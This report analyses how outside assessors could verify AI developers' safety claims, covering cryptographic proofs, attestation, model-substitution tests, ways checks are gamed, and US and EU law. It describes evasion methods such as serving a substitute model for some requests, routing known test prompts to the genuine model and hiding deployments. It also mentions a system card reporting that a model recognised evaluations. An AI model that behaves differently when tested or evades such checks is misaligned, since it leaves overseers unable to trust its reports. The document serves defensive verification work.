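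Even with an independent cloud company, an attacker could forge attestations if the chip's secrets leaked, and researchers have already found several ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on chips from different makers, so that readers can choose which attestation to trust. But a flaw in any one of those chips could then expose the weights.

### Proving an answer mathematically

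A zero-knowledge proof lets Northmere prove that a calculation gave a certain result while hiding some of the numbers used, here the model's weights. The proof doesn't depend on a chip maker.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to test results. The paper's software converts a model into a long list of equations that hold only if every step of the calculation was correct. The developer runs the model on a test question and produces a proof that the equations hold for weights with a particular hash. Anyone can check the proof with a small public key. The developer can combine the proofs for a whole test into a single claim, such as "the model with this hash answered 81 per cent correctly".

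In 2024, the method was far too slow for useful language models. The largest language model South and colleagues tested was a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 parameters, and proving a single token took 2,781 seconds. At that rate, a 100-token answer would have taken 77 hours unless several computers shared the work.

Progress since then has been fast. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the zkLLM system takes 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), published on 2 November, introduced FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's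 overhead at 70 to 95 times. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a competing system and compares it with FlashProve.

| System | Largest language model | Cost of a proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds per token | Yes |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | 70 to 95 times ordinary use | Yes |
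| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times ordinary use | No |

At these speeds, a developer could feasibly prove the results of a simple test. According to Solberg, FlashProve handles about 111 tokens a second on one H100 and by default proves one token of output for each passage of 1,024 tokens, which suits multiple-choice questions. A test of 10,000 questions, each 1,024 tokens long, would take one GPU about 26 hours. Tests in which a model works for hours as an agent are not yet feasible, because the longest sequence Solberg proved was 16,384 tokens.

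Proving every answer a popular service gives would be far too expensive. At Sable's price of 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, proving Northmere's 2 billion daily requests would cost $128 million. But proving 300 random requests would cost only about $19 and would have a 95 per cent chance of catching a day on which 1 per cent of answers came from another model. Proofs for a frontier model would cost more, though even a hundred times that price would be affordable. Northmere would have to commit to all the day's answers before someone else chose the 300. It could produce the proofs later, an approach South and colleagues call "predict, then prove".

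Using Sable this way has two problems. Each proof reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. The second problem also affects FlashProve. Both systems prove the output of a simplified model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary AI arithmetic gives slightly different results on different hardware. In Solberg's tests, the most likely token in Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B differed from the original's at about 14 per cent of positions. For an exact proof, Northmere would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers.

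In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026), an independent researcher, proposes checking random parts of the ordinary calculation instead. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10 per cent would require about 6.6 times as much work per proof. The lightweight method in *Towards Verifiable AI* also gives up some certainty. It records the calculation on Llama-2-7B in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only small samples of it, including some of the weights.

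### Testing the service from outside

An assessor can test a service without the developer's help by comparing its answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same 25 prompts many times to both and counted how often two answers had the same token in the same position. They then calculated:

difference = similarity within the trusted answers + similarity within the service's answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups

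Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree at 12 positions on average, two from the service also agree at 12, and an answer from the trusted copy agrees with one from the service at only 9. The difference is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To test whether chance could explain this result, the assessor mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the difference, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the random splits give 6 or more, the assessor concludes that the service differs from the trusted copy.

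With about ten answers per prompt, or 250 from each source, the test detected a typical alteration 77 per cent of the time. The alterations included compressing the model to save money and adding a hidden watermark to its text. In a separate experiment, the test usually detected even a brief round of extra training. When Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Llama models in 2024, the answers from 11 differed from those produced by the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

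A provider can defeat the test by using a substitute model for only some of its answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that when a compressed model produced 20 per cent of the answers, the test detected the substitution no more often than it raised false alarms. They also point out that a provider could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

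Newer tests detect substitution more reliably. With 200 queries, *API-TAIL* (2026) detected a substitute model answering 10 per cent of requests between 33 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and prompts, and kept false alarms below 10 per cent. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calculates that detecting a share one-tenth as large takes about 10 times as many queries if the substitute's responses have obvious patterns, and about 100 times as many if they closely resemble the real model's.

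A pass is therefore weak evidence, as *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) warns after applying Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers of OpenAI's models. A failure is not conclusive either, because an honest developer tested daily will fail about 18 times a year if the test has a 5 per cent false alarm rate. The assessor should repeat a failed test with new prompts before accusing anyone.

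Another difficulty with closed models is that only the developer has a copy to compare with. Northmere's assessor could solve this by collecting a few hundred sample answers while M is in the enclave for its evaluation. The assessor would have to use the same standing instructions as the public service, since different instructions also change a model's answers.

### A daily check of the served weights

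Northmere could combine a hash and an attestation in a daily indicator. Every morning, the assessor sends each server a fresh random number, which prevents the server from reusing an old report. The server's chip returns a signed statement containing that number, a hash of the software and a hash of the weights. The assessor's own program checks the signatures and compares the weights with those in the evaluation, then publishes a record like this invented one:

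```json
{
  "date": "2026-11-20",
  "check": "served-weights",
  "servers_declared": 4200,
  "attestations_valid": 4200,
  "weights_matching": 4200,
  "result": "pass"
}
```

This is much better evidence than Northmere's own file. If 300 of the servers were running a cheaper model, Northmere would have to break the chips' protection to hide it. But the check covers only the weights on the servers Northmere has listed, and only at the time of the report.

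| What happens at Northmere | Why the check still passes | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer deletes a safety rule from the system prompt, the model's standing instructions | The weights are the same | A hash of the prompt |
| The misuse classifier stops blocking requests | It runs on other servers | Test requests that it ought to block |
| The model gains access to the web | The weights are the same | A hash of the list of permitted tools |
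| A server loads another model at noon and restores M overnight | The check runs in the morning | Enclave software that refuses to load other weights |
| Fifty more servers run a version of M without safety training | Nobody listed them | Independent evidence of what Northmere's computers are doing |

Song argues that a commitment should cover everything that shapes an answer, including number formats, hidden prompts and the rule for choosing each token. Everything except the weights is small, so hashing it takes almost no computation. But some of these components change constantly. A prompt that includes today's date would have a new hash every day, so Northmere should hash the template and let the date vary.

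Northmere could leave the 4,200 servers idle, let them pass the check every day and send all its customer traffic to other servers. Schnabl and colleagues' design prevents this by having the customer's software check the attestation and then encrypt each request so that only the attested enclave can read it.

### Deployments that nobody declared

To find a second deployment, the assessor needs evidence about computers that Northmere hasn't mentioned. Most methods for this come from research on how countries could verify an agreement to limit AI.

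*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips do, outsiders check the record, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left for a violation. This works better for training than for serving a model. Suppose Northmere has 10,000 chips, which gives it 240,000 chip-hours a day. A large training run would use a substantial part of that. But if eight chips can run one copy of M, a secret copy needs only 192 chip-hours a day, or 0.08 per cent of the total, so the accounts would have to be extremely accurate to reveal it.

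An assessor could also monitor traffic in and out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a scheme in which the assessor hashes and timestamps all of this traffic, and the operator must later show that its declared work accounts for it. An undeclared service with outside customers would produce traffic that Northmere couldn't explain. The scheme does not cover computers in other buildings.

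Electricity use can reveal training, because thousands of chips working in step make a data centre's power consumption rise and fall in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports a method that detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The most effective disguise tested concealed training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method still detected at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way. These results come from simulated data centres, and the method isn't designed to tell one model's customer traffic from another's.

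*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using inspections, suppliers' records, and satellite or infrared images to find an entire undeclared data centre. These methods are realistic for governments but not for an assessor contracted to one company. A small hidden deployment on rented computers would probably be discovered only through a bill or an employee. An indicator should therefore be labelled as covering only declared servers.

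### How FedRAMP manages without cryptographic proof

FedRAMP does not generally require cryptographic proof that a provider's evidence is true. At Larkfield, the assessor reads the code that produces the nightly login count, reruns it and compares the result with other records. Larkfield can lose its certification if its evidence is false. If it knowingly deceives its government customers to get paid, it may also owe triple damages under the False Claims Act.

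This is a sensible choice for most cloud security evidence. A zero-knowledge proof of Larkfield's query would have correctly shown that all 410 accounts in the identity provider complied, but it would have missed the 15 accounts on the build server because Larkfield chose to query only the identity provider. An assessor who spends an afternoon checking the hosting company's bill is more likely to find that kind of omission.

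Cryptography is more useful where the assessor isn't allowed to look. A cloud provider can usually show an assessor its login settings without much risk, but an AI developer has good reason not to hand over its weights, and an assessor has good reason to keep test questions secret. Enclaves are therefore worth the trouble for evaluations. A signed log takes so little work that Northmere should keep one in any case.

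For the servers themselves, ordinary access may be enough. If the assessor could log in to 40 of Northmere's 4,200 servers, chosen at random that morning, and hash the weights in their memory, the assessor would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 300 running the cheaper model. This check would need no special chips, but the assessor would have to repeat it regularly because Northmere could load a different model the next day.

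## How standing indicators can be gamed, and what limits it

Northmere's engineers wrote most of the nightly checks and know the pass rule for every one, so the company could get a pass without doing the work a check is meant to verify. Companies in other fields have gamed checks this way, or are accused of doing so, by inventing evidence, building a product that behaves well only under test, raising a number without achieving what it was meant to measure, and leaving the worst system out of the count.

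### Invented evidence

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies pass security audits such as SOC 2. In March 2026, a former customer using the pseudonym DeepDelver published *Delve*, a long set of allegations against the company. According to DeepDelver (2026), the software offered customers ready-written minutes of board meetings that had never taken place and marked security training as complete for employees who had done none.

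The best evidence came from a leak of 494 SOC 2 reports. One sentence about scanning devices appeared in 493 of them. All 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor could not test the response to security incidents because none had occurred, and all were missing the same word from that sentence. All 259 also recorded no significant changes to people, roles or responsibilities. If each company had a 95 per cent chance of completing its audit period without such a change, the chance that all 259 did so is about 1 in 590,000.

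But the leaked reports were drafts, so Delve might have filled in standard conclusions for the auditors to replace. DeepDelver maintains that the auditors simply signed them, and points to drafts that contained a verdict before the customer had described its system.

Delve denies the allegations. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Kaushik, attributes them to an attacker who bought the product under false pretences and stole company data. Kaushik calls the posts a mix of fabricated claims and selective screenshots and says the templates were only starting points, but concedes that Delve "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to" as it grew. Delve has dropped some audit firms, halted automation that interacts with audits and offered customers free re-audits. A company might take these steps to calm its customers even if the allegations were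 false. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator has removed Delve from its directory, which Delve's other founder described as "parting ways".

Invented results are as easy to put in a JSON file as in a Word document. Under 20x, the assessor should read the query and rerun it, so Larkfield's invented figures would at least have to match the records in its identity provider. A common format also makes copying easier to detect. Each Delve customer normally saw only its own report, and the repeated sentences were discovered because a leak allowed hundreds of reports to be compared. An agency with fifty providers' records in one database could make that comparison in minutes.

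### Cars that passed only in the laboratory

Volkswagen's emissions test results were accurate for the test but not for normal driving. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected an emissions test. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during a test and reduced them in normal driving, when some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

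Volkswagen's software could detect the emissions test because the test was always the same. It used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. Together, these inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure", according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The cars would have kept passing even if they had been tested every day in the same laboratory.

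Krisher and Daly (2015) report that researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by testing cars on the road. Chris Grundler, who headed the EPA's office of transportation and air quality, disputed that the agency would never have caught Volkswagen on its own. He said that European regulators had been looking into the company's on-road emissions since 2012 and that the EPA had let them take the lead (Associated Press, *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating*, 2015). Even so, cars with the software had been on sale for about six years.

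OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model recognised evaluations, so a model that passes an evaluation may behave differently in use.

### Numbers that improve on their own

People can also raise a number without deceiving anyone. A measure becomes less informative once people treat it as a target, which economists call Goodhart's law.

FedRAMP's own count of authorizations is a fair example. ProPublica reports that the programme boasted of record numbers of new authorizations while it had its smallest budget in a decade, and that its director described the remaining staff as "entirely focused on" delivering them at a record pace. Microsoft's GCC High, whose security the reviewers did not understand, counts the same towards the total as a service whose security they did. The case is not clear-cut, because faster reviews were valuable to agencies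 that had suffered from long waits, and nobody has shown that the newly authorized services are less secure. GSA says the programme now has stronger oversight.

Car mileage figures fit the pattern more closely, because the number on the window sticker improved while the car used as much petrol as before. Some of those figures were plainly dishonest, though. Earlier in 2015, the EPA had updated its mileage tests after catching some carmakers with inflated estimates on their stickers, according to the Associated Press.

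Northmere could get the same result through ordinary diligence. Suppose it tests its misuse classifier every day with the same 1,000 dangerous requests. Whenever one gets through, an engineer adds it to the classifier's training data. After six months the classifier blocks 99 per cent of the test requests, up from 95, but it may be no better at blocking new ones.

### Leaving the troublesome system out

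In December 2020, Georgia Tech and its research corporation submitted a supposedly campus-wide cybersecurity score of 98 to the US Department of Defense. According to the Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*, the government alleged that no campus-wide system existed and that the score described a "fictitious" environment that would never handle defence data. The government also alleged that a laboratory doing sensitive cyber-defence research did not install, update or run antivirus tools on its computers until December 2021.

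The parties settled in 2025 without a finding of liability. Georgia Tech told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) that the government had mischaracterised its commitment to cybersecurity. If the allegations were right, the score could have been correct for the environment it described, and an automated system would have reported the same score each day.

For AI developers, the most important system outside the boundary is probably the unreleased model that staff already use. Gomez and colleagues found that current external assurance largely does not cover the risks from such internal use.

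A developer can also move an indicator's boundary after reporting has started. Suppose Northmere carries out 10,000 training runs in a month and monitors 9,700, so it reports 97 per cent. The next month it does the same work but relabels the 300 unmonitored runs as "infrastructure tests", which the indicator does not count. It now reports 100 per cent, although it monitors no more runs than before. Publishing the total number of runs, with every exclusion and the reason for it, would make this change obvious but would not reveal runs that were never included in the total.

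### Preparing for a script and preparing for an expert

A developer can easily prepare for a fixed check by running it privately, seeing what fails and adjusting the system until it passes. An expert, by contrast, might ask to see last Tuesday's failed jobs, notice that one of them restarted without a monitor, and ask to talk to the engineer who restarted it. No one at Northmere could prepare for that last request, because it depends on what the expert found in the failed jobs.

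Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors be able to define the measures and criteria, instead of validating ones the company has already chosen. FedRAMP 20x leaves most of that choice to the provider. This seems tolerable for login security, where a poor measure is fairly easy to spot, but much less tolerable for a test of whether a model is dangerous.

Companies can mislead experts too. In December 2025, a grand jury indicted Danielle Hillmer, a former manager at a government contractor, over a cloud platform sold as meeting FedRAMP's High baseline. The Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025) alleges that, during audits in 2020 and 2021, Hillmer told others to hide the system's true state from assessors in tests and demonstrations. Hillmer has pleaded not guilty. ProPublica identifies the employer as Accenture,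 which faces no charges and says it brought the matter to the government's attention.

The best defence of constant checking is that faking good security for a year costs a company more than faking it for a fortnight. Suppose that protecting its model weights properly would cost Northmere $1 million a year, and that keeping up a convincing pretence would cost $10,000 a day in staff time. Deceiving an assessor who visits for ten days a year would cost $100,000, but deceiving a daily check would cost $3.65 million. Northmere would then save money by protecting the weights.

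That reasoning holds only while the pretence takes daily work. Once Volkswagen had written its software, it could pass each further test with no extra work. Frequent checks therefore help against companies that tidy up just before an inspection, but do little against a deception that runs automatically.

### Surprise and new tests

Unannounced checks make staging harder because the company has to be ready all the time. Suppose Northmere switches off an expensive monitor on one day in ten. An assessor who checks on 12 random days a year has a 72 per cent chance of finding the monitor off at least once, and checking on 29 days would raise that to 95 per cent. FedRAMP gives up some of this advantage by announcing its Security Inbox tests in advance.

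Surprise checks are difficult to arrange because an outside assessor needs a badge, an account and someone to answer questions, so the company usually hears first. Assessors who already work inside the company avoid much of this problem. The check also has to resemble ordinary use, because a surprise visit would not have caught Volkswagen if the assessor had put the car through the usual laboratory test.

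The EPA changed its tests for that reason. On 25 September, EPA (2015) told manufacturers that, in addition to the standard cycles, it might test any vehicle under conditions "reasonably" expected in normal driving. It did not disclose the details. "They don't need to know," Grundler said, as Good Morning America reported. Less than six weeks later, the EPA accused Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche of using another illegal device, this time in 3.0-litre diesels. In its timeline, the EPA does not credit the new tests with the discovery, but the timing suggests they helped.

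New tests have drawbacks. The EPA warned carmakers that extra testing could delay their approvals, and Gomez and colleagues expect frequent audits to slow development and safety teams. Changing the questions also makes it harder to compare this month's score with last month's. If Northmere's classifier blocks 95 per cent of requests in May and 90 per cent in June, it may have become worse, or the June requests may have been harder.

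An assessor could deal with this by keeping half of the test fixed. Suppose the classifier blocks 99 per cent of 500 old requests and 90 per cent of 500 new ones. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than three percentage points, so either Northmere has tuned the classifier to the old requests or the new ones are harder. The assessor can find out which by running both halves on a copy of the classifier from before Northmere first saw the old requests. If that copy does equally well on both, tuning is the more likely explanation.

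### Random samples of raw records

An assessor who doubts a daily summary can ask for some of the records behind it. If a fraction f of the records are false and the assessor examines n of them at random, the chance of drawing at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of Northmere's records are false, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false record. The total number of records barely affects this chance when the collection is large, so a sample of 300 works about as well for 2 billion requests as for 2 million.

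The formula assumes that assessors recognise every false record they see. If they recognise only a fraction r, f becomes f × r, and the chance of success can fall sharply.

| False records | Records examined | False records the assessor would recognise | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | All | 95% |
| 1% | 300 | All | 95% |
| 1% | 300 | Half | 78% |
| 1% | 300 | One in ten | 26% |
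| 0.1% | 300 | All | 26% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | All | 95% |

An assessor cannot tell whether an entry marked "monitored: yes" is false just by reading it. They have to find the monitor's output for that run and check that the times agree. At 20 minutes per record, checking 300 records would take 100 hours.

The assessor also needs a complete list to sample from, which Larkfield's identity provider would not supply because it omits the build server's accounts. Northmere should put its records in a signed log before the assessor chooses any, so that it can't correct the chosen ones afterwards.

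Random sampling is best at finding large-scale falsification. If Northmere has falsified a single record out of a million, the one for the night an unreleased model got onto the internet, a sample of 300 has a 0.03 per cent chance of including it. An assessor should therefore add every record of certain rare events, such as manual overrides and monitor failures, to the random sample.

### Staff who report

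The engineer who falsified that record knows about it, and very often a colleague does too. The Georgia Tech case began when two former members of the university's cybersecurity team, Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza, sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals bring a case on the government's behalf and share in any money recovered. They received $201,250, or 23 per cent of the settlement, about three years after suing.

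The Act concerns claims on government money. It would probably not cover an AI developer that misled the public about a safety test but did not deceive a government customer. A scheme for safety indicators would need its own protections for staff who report to the assessor, including a confidential way to do so, a ban on retaliation, and confidentiality agreements that exempt these reports. The argument over OpenAI's dismissals in October shows why staff need to know beforehand what they may tell an assessor.

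Indicators could make these reports more useful by giving people specific claims to make. An assessor can check "the list of training runs leaves out the second cluster" in an afternoon, while "management doesn't care about safety" is hard to investigate. The specific claim may still expose the person who reported it, since perhaps only five people know about the cluster. Anonymity can also make reports harder to evaluate. For example, outsiders can't easily judge Delve's claim that the anonymous DeepDelver posts came from an attacker. A reporting channel that reveals the person's identity to the assessor but not to the company would be fairer to both sides.

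Assessors may also need a confidential way to report concerns, since the company they assess usually pays them. ProPublica reports that FedRAMP encouraged assessment firms to tell its reviewers privately about concerns they would not raise with their clients or put in official reports. People who had worked with the programme said this revealed problems the government might otherwise never have learned about, but acknowledged that it undermined the idea of an independent assessor. It also had limited effect, since FedRAMP authorized GCC High despite the assessors' private warnings.

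### Penalties for false statements

Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. That comes to about $7,300 per affected vehicle, not counting its other settlements. If convicted, Hillmer faces up to 20 years in prison for wire fraud, up to 10 for major government fraud and up to five for each of two counts of obstructing an audit.

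Large penalties deter only people who expect to get caught. If Volkswagen's managers had thought they had a 1 per cent chance of being caught, the expected penalty would have been about $73 per vehicle, which might well have seemed cheaper than fixing the engines. Better detection and heavier penalties therefore strengthen each other.

Penalties may also fall on the wrong company. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certifications are flawed, the businesses that relied on them may be liable. For AI developers, the safest rule is FedRAMP's, which holds the provider responsible for its whole evidence package.

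Lies are easier to prove in machine-readable indicators than in general assurances. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that "we take model security seriously" is a lie, but "On 20 November, 4,200 of 4,200 servers were running the evaluated weights" is either true or false, provided that the developer has defined "server". Vague definitions weaken this advantage, because if Northmere never specified what counts as a training run, it can always say that it honestly thought the 300 relabelled runs did not count.

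Penalties should be for falsifying records rather than for failing checks. If Northmere loses a contract whenever its monitor reads below 99 per cent, an engineer who sees 98.6 has a strong reason to change the number. If a failure leads only to questions and a repair deadline, while changing the number can end a career, most engineers will leave it alone.

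## Who would require the evidence, receive it and act on it

Cloud providers produce FedRAMP's evidence because they would otherwise lose federal customers. Federal policy directs agencies to use FedRAMP when they buy cloud services, a single office writes the rules for every provider, and a provider that breaks them can lose its certification. AI safety has only parts of this arrangement. Several US states and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to provide evidence, with fines for withholding it. But developers write most of their own safety rules, and customers are usually free to keep using a model whose safeguards have failed.

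FedRAMP's own authority has limits; for example, agencies adopted Microsoft's GCC High before FedRAMP had finished reviewing it. But agencies that ignore the process can face consequences. Elevate's *FedRAMP 2026* (2026), a consultancy's notes from an April FedRAMP meeting, describes an agency IT division that refused to follow the process because it thought it a waste of time. The agency's inspector general found the division non-compliant, and it had to change course. For providers, the last grace periods in CR26 end on 1 February 2028, and services that still don't comply will lose their certification, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* (2026).

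### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. With each new or substantially modified model, they must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, for which a system card is enough. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

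A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies much of California's law but is stricter in places. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any change in the three-monthly schedule. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and that period can start as soon as they know enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so they can't gain time by delaying their own conclusion.

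California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $3 million for repeat violations. On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to lead enforcement of the act, according to Crowell & Moring.

Neither law specifies a data format or requires anyone outside the company to check the evidence. Both also define incidents narrowly, so the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm.

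Suppose Northmere discovers that one route to its model ran without the misuse classifier for three weeks, and it knows of no resulting harm. The lapse would probably not be a critical safety incident in either state. It might still be a violation, because both laws penalise a developer for failing to follow its own framework, but Northmere would have no clear duty to report it.

That penalty also discourages developers from publishing indicators. If Northmere published a daily figure for the share of requests its classifier screened, each failure could become evidence against it, and its lawyers would probably advise it to publish less or make vaguer promises. A law that required indicators could avoid this by exempting from the penalty failures that the developer reports promptly and repairs on time.

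California's law also protects safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. It does not cover reports to outside assessors, so an engineer who told an assessor about an unlisted server would have to rely on other laws for protection.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply.

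Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer gives the Commission's AI Office its safety framework and, generally by the time a model goes on the market, a report on that model's risks. The developer must update the report if something seriously undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable, and generally every six months for its most capable models. Northmere's missing classifier could therefore require an update even if nobody was hurt. A developer has five days to make an initial report of stolen weights, and between two and 15 days for other serious incidents.

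The code also requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. They examine the model, but nobody has to audit the company's daily operations. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. The model reports are still mostly prose and have no common schema like FedRAMP's.

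### Laws on outside audits

Illinois went further than California or New York in July 2026, when its governor signed a law that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a check on the developer's compliance. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor gets access to all necessary materials but must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. The yearly schedule matches that of audits under Rev5, although an auditor could use daily records if the developer kept them.

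Other states have focused on who is qualified to do the checking. California's governor signed two bills on 9 September, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. These laws should make it easier to find a qualified assessor, but they do not appear to oblige a developer to hire one. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study of a similar framework, due on 1 November. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), introduced in May, would add third-party verification to the RAISE Act.

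| Law or bill | Regular evidence | Incident deadline | Recipient | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Risk summary at release; internal-use summary every 3 months | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | None required |
| New York, from January 2027 | As in California | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | None required |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Framework; regular internal-use summaries | 72 hours | Emergency management agency; attorney general for incidents | Yearly audit from 2028 |
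| EU, enforceable since August 2026 | Model report at release; regular updates under the code | 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | Model evaluators, with exceptions |
| FRONTIER Act, pending | As in California, plus assessors' reports | 72 hours | Commerce Department | Yearly audit; licensed verifier for the largest |

### The federal bills

The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), comes closest to requiring machine-readable evidence. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would require developers to provide the summaries they publish at each release in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". A new Under Secretary of Commerce could specify the format.

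The machine-readable requirement applies only when a developer releases or substantially modifies a model. Northmere could publish a valid JSON file on 1 October and would not have to update it when an engineer weakened the classifier on 13 October.

The bill relies on people to find such changes. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If it decided that an earlier finding of adequate safeguards was no longer valid, it would have to say so within seven days. This requirement resembles Brundage and colleagues' proposal that findings should lapse. Indicators could alert the verifier when something had changed.

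The developer would still choose its verifier, but the verifier would have a reason to be strict because the government could revoke its licence if a model the verifier had assessed turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The government could not revoke the licence on this ground if the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Fathom, which advocates independent verification, praises this arrangement because competing verifiers can improve their methods without Congress rewriting the law. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes critics who objected to an "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft and to its data-sharing requirements.

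A more basic difficulty is that, under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and no indicator could settle the disagreement.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day.

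Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own, which Politico published on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the bill also requires third-party evaluators but lets them certify themselves and gives the Commerce Department no power to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The accusations against Delve suggest that this could happen. If developers can choose lenient evaluators and no evaluator can lose a licence, strict evaluators will need some other way to attract clients.

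Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would need a court order to block a model, and the court would have to consider the harm the order might do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Court review would protect developers from arbitrary orders, a real concern if officials dislike a particular company, but the delay could matter in an emergency.

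In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft bill put the company's existing proposals into legislative language and left out some newer ideas. Cimino also said the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

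### A condition of purchase

A government that buys AI services could demand safety indicators in its contracts. It would not need a new regulator, because developers could put the results in the supplement that FedRAMP already allows. The False Claims Act would also cover lies developers tell to get paid. States may keep this option even if Congress overrides their safety laws, since the FRONTIER Act would preserve state rules on procurement.

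The main objection is that a buyer's influence is limited by the value of its contracts. Suppose Northmere makes $100 million a year in profit from federal agencies. It would accept indicators that cost $20 million a year, but would give up the contracts rather than accept a condition that cost $150 million. It might also limit the evidence to the government version of its service and leave out unreleased models. Agencies that came to depend on the model would hesitate to cancel their contracts.

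### A duty in law

A law can cover developers with no government customers and models that have not been released. It can also make results comparable by requiring every developer to use the same definitions. Under the current state laws, two developers could count "training runs" differently and both comply.

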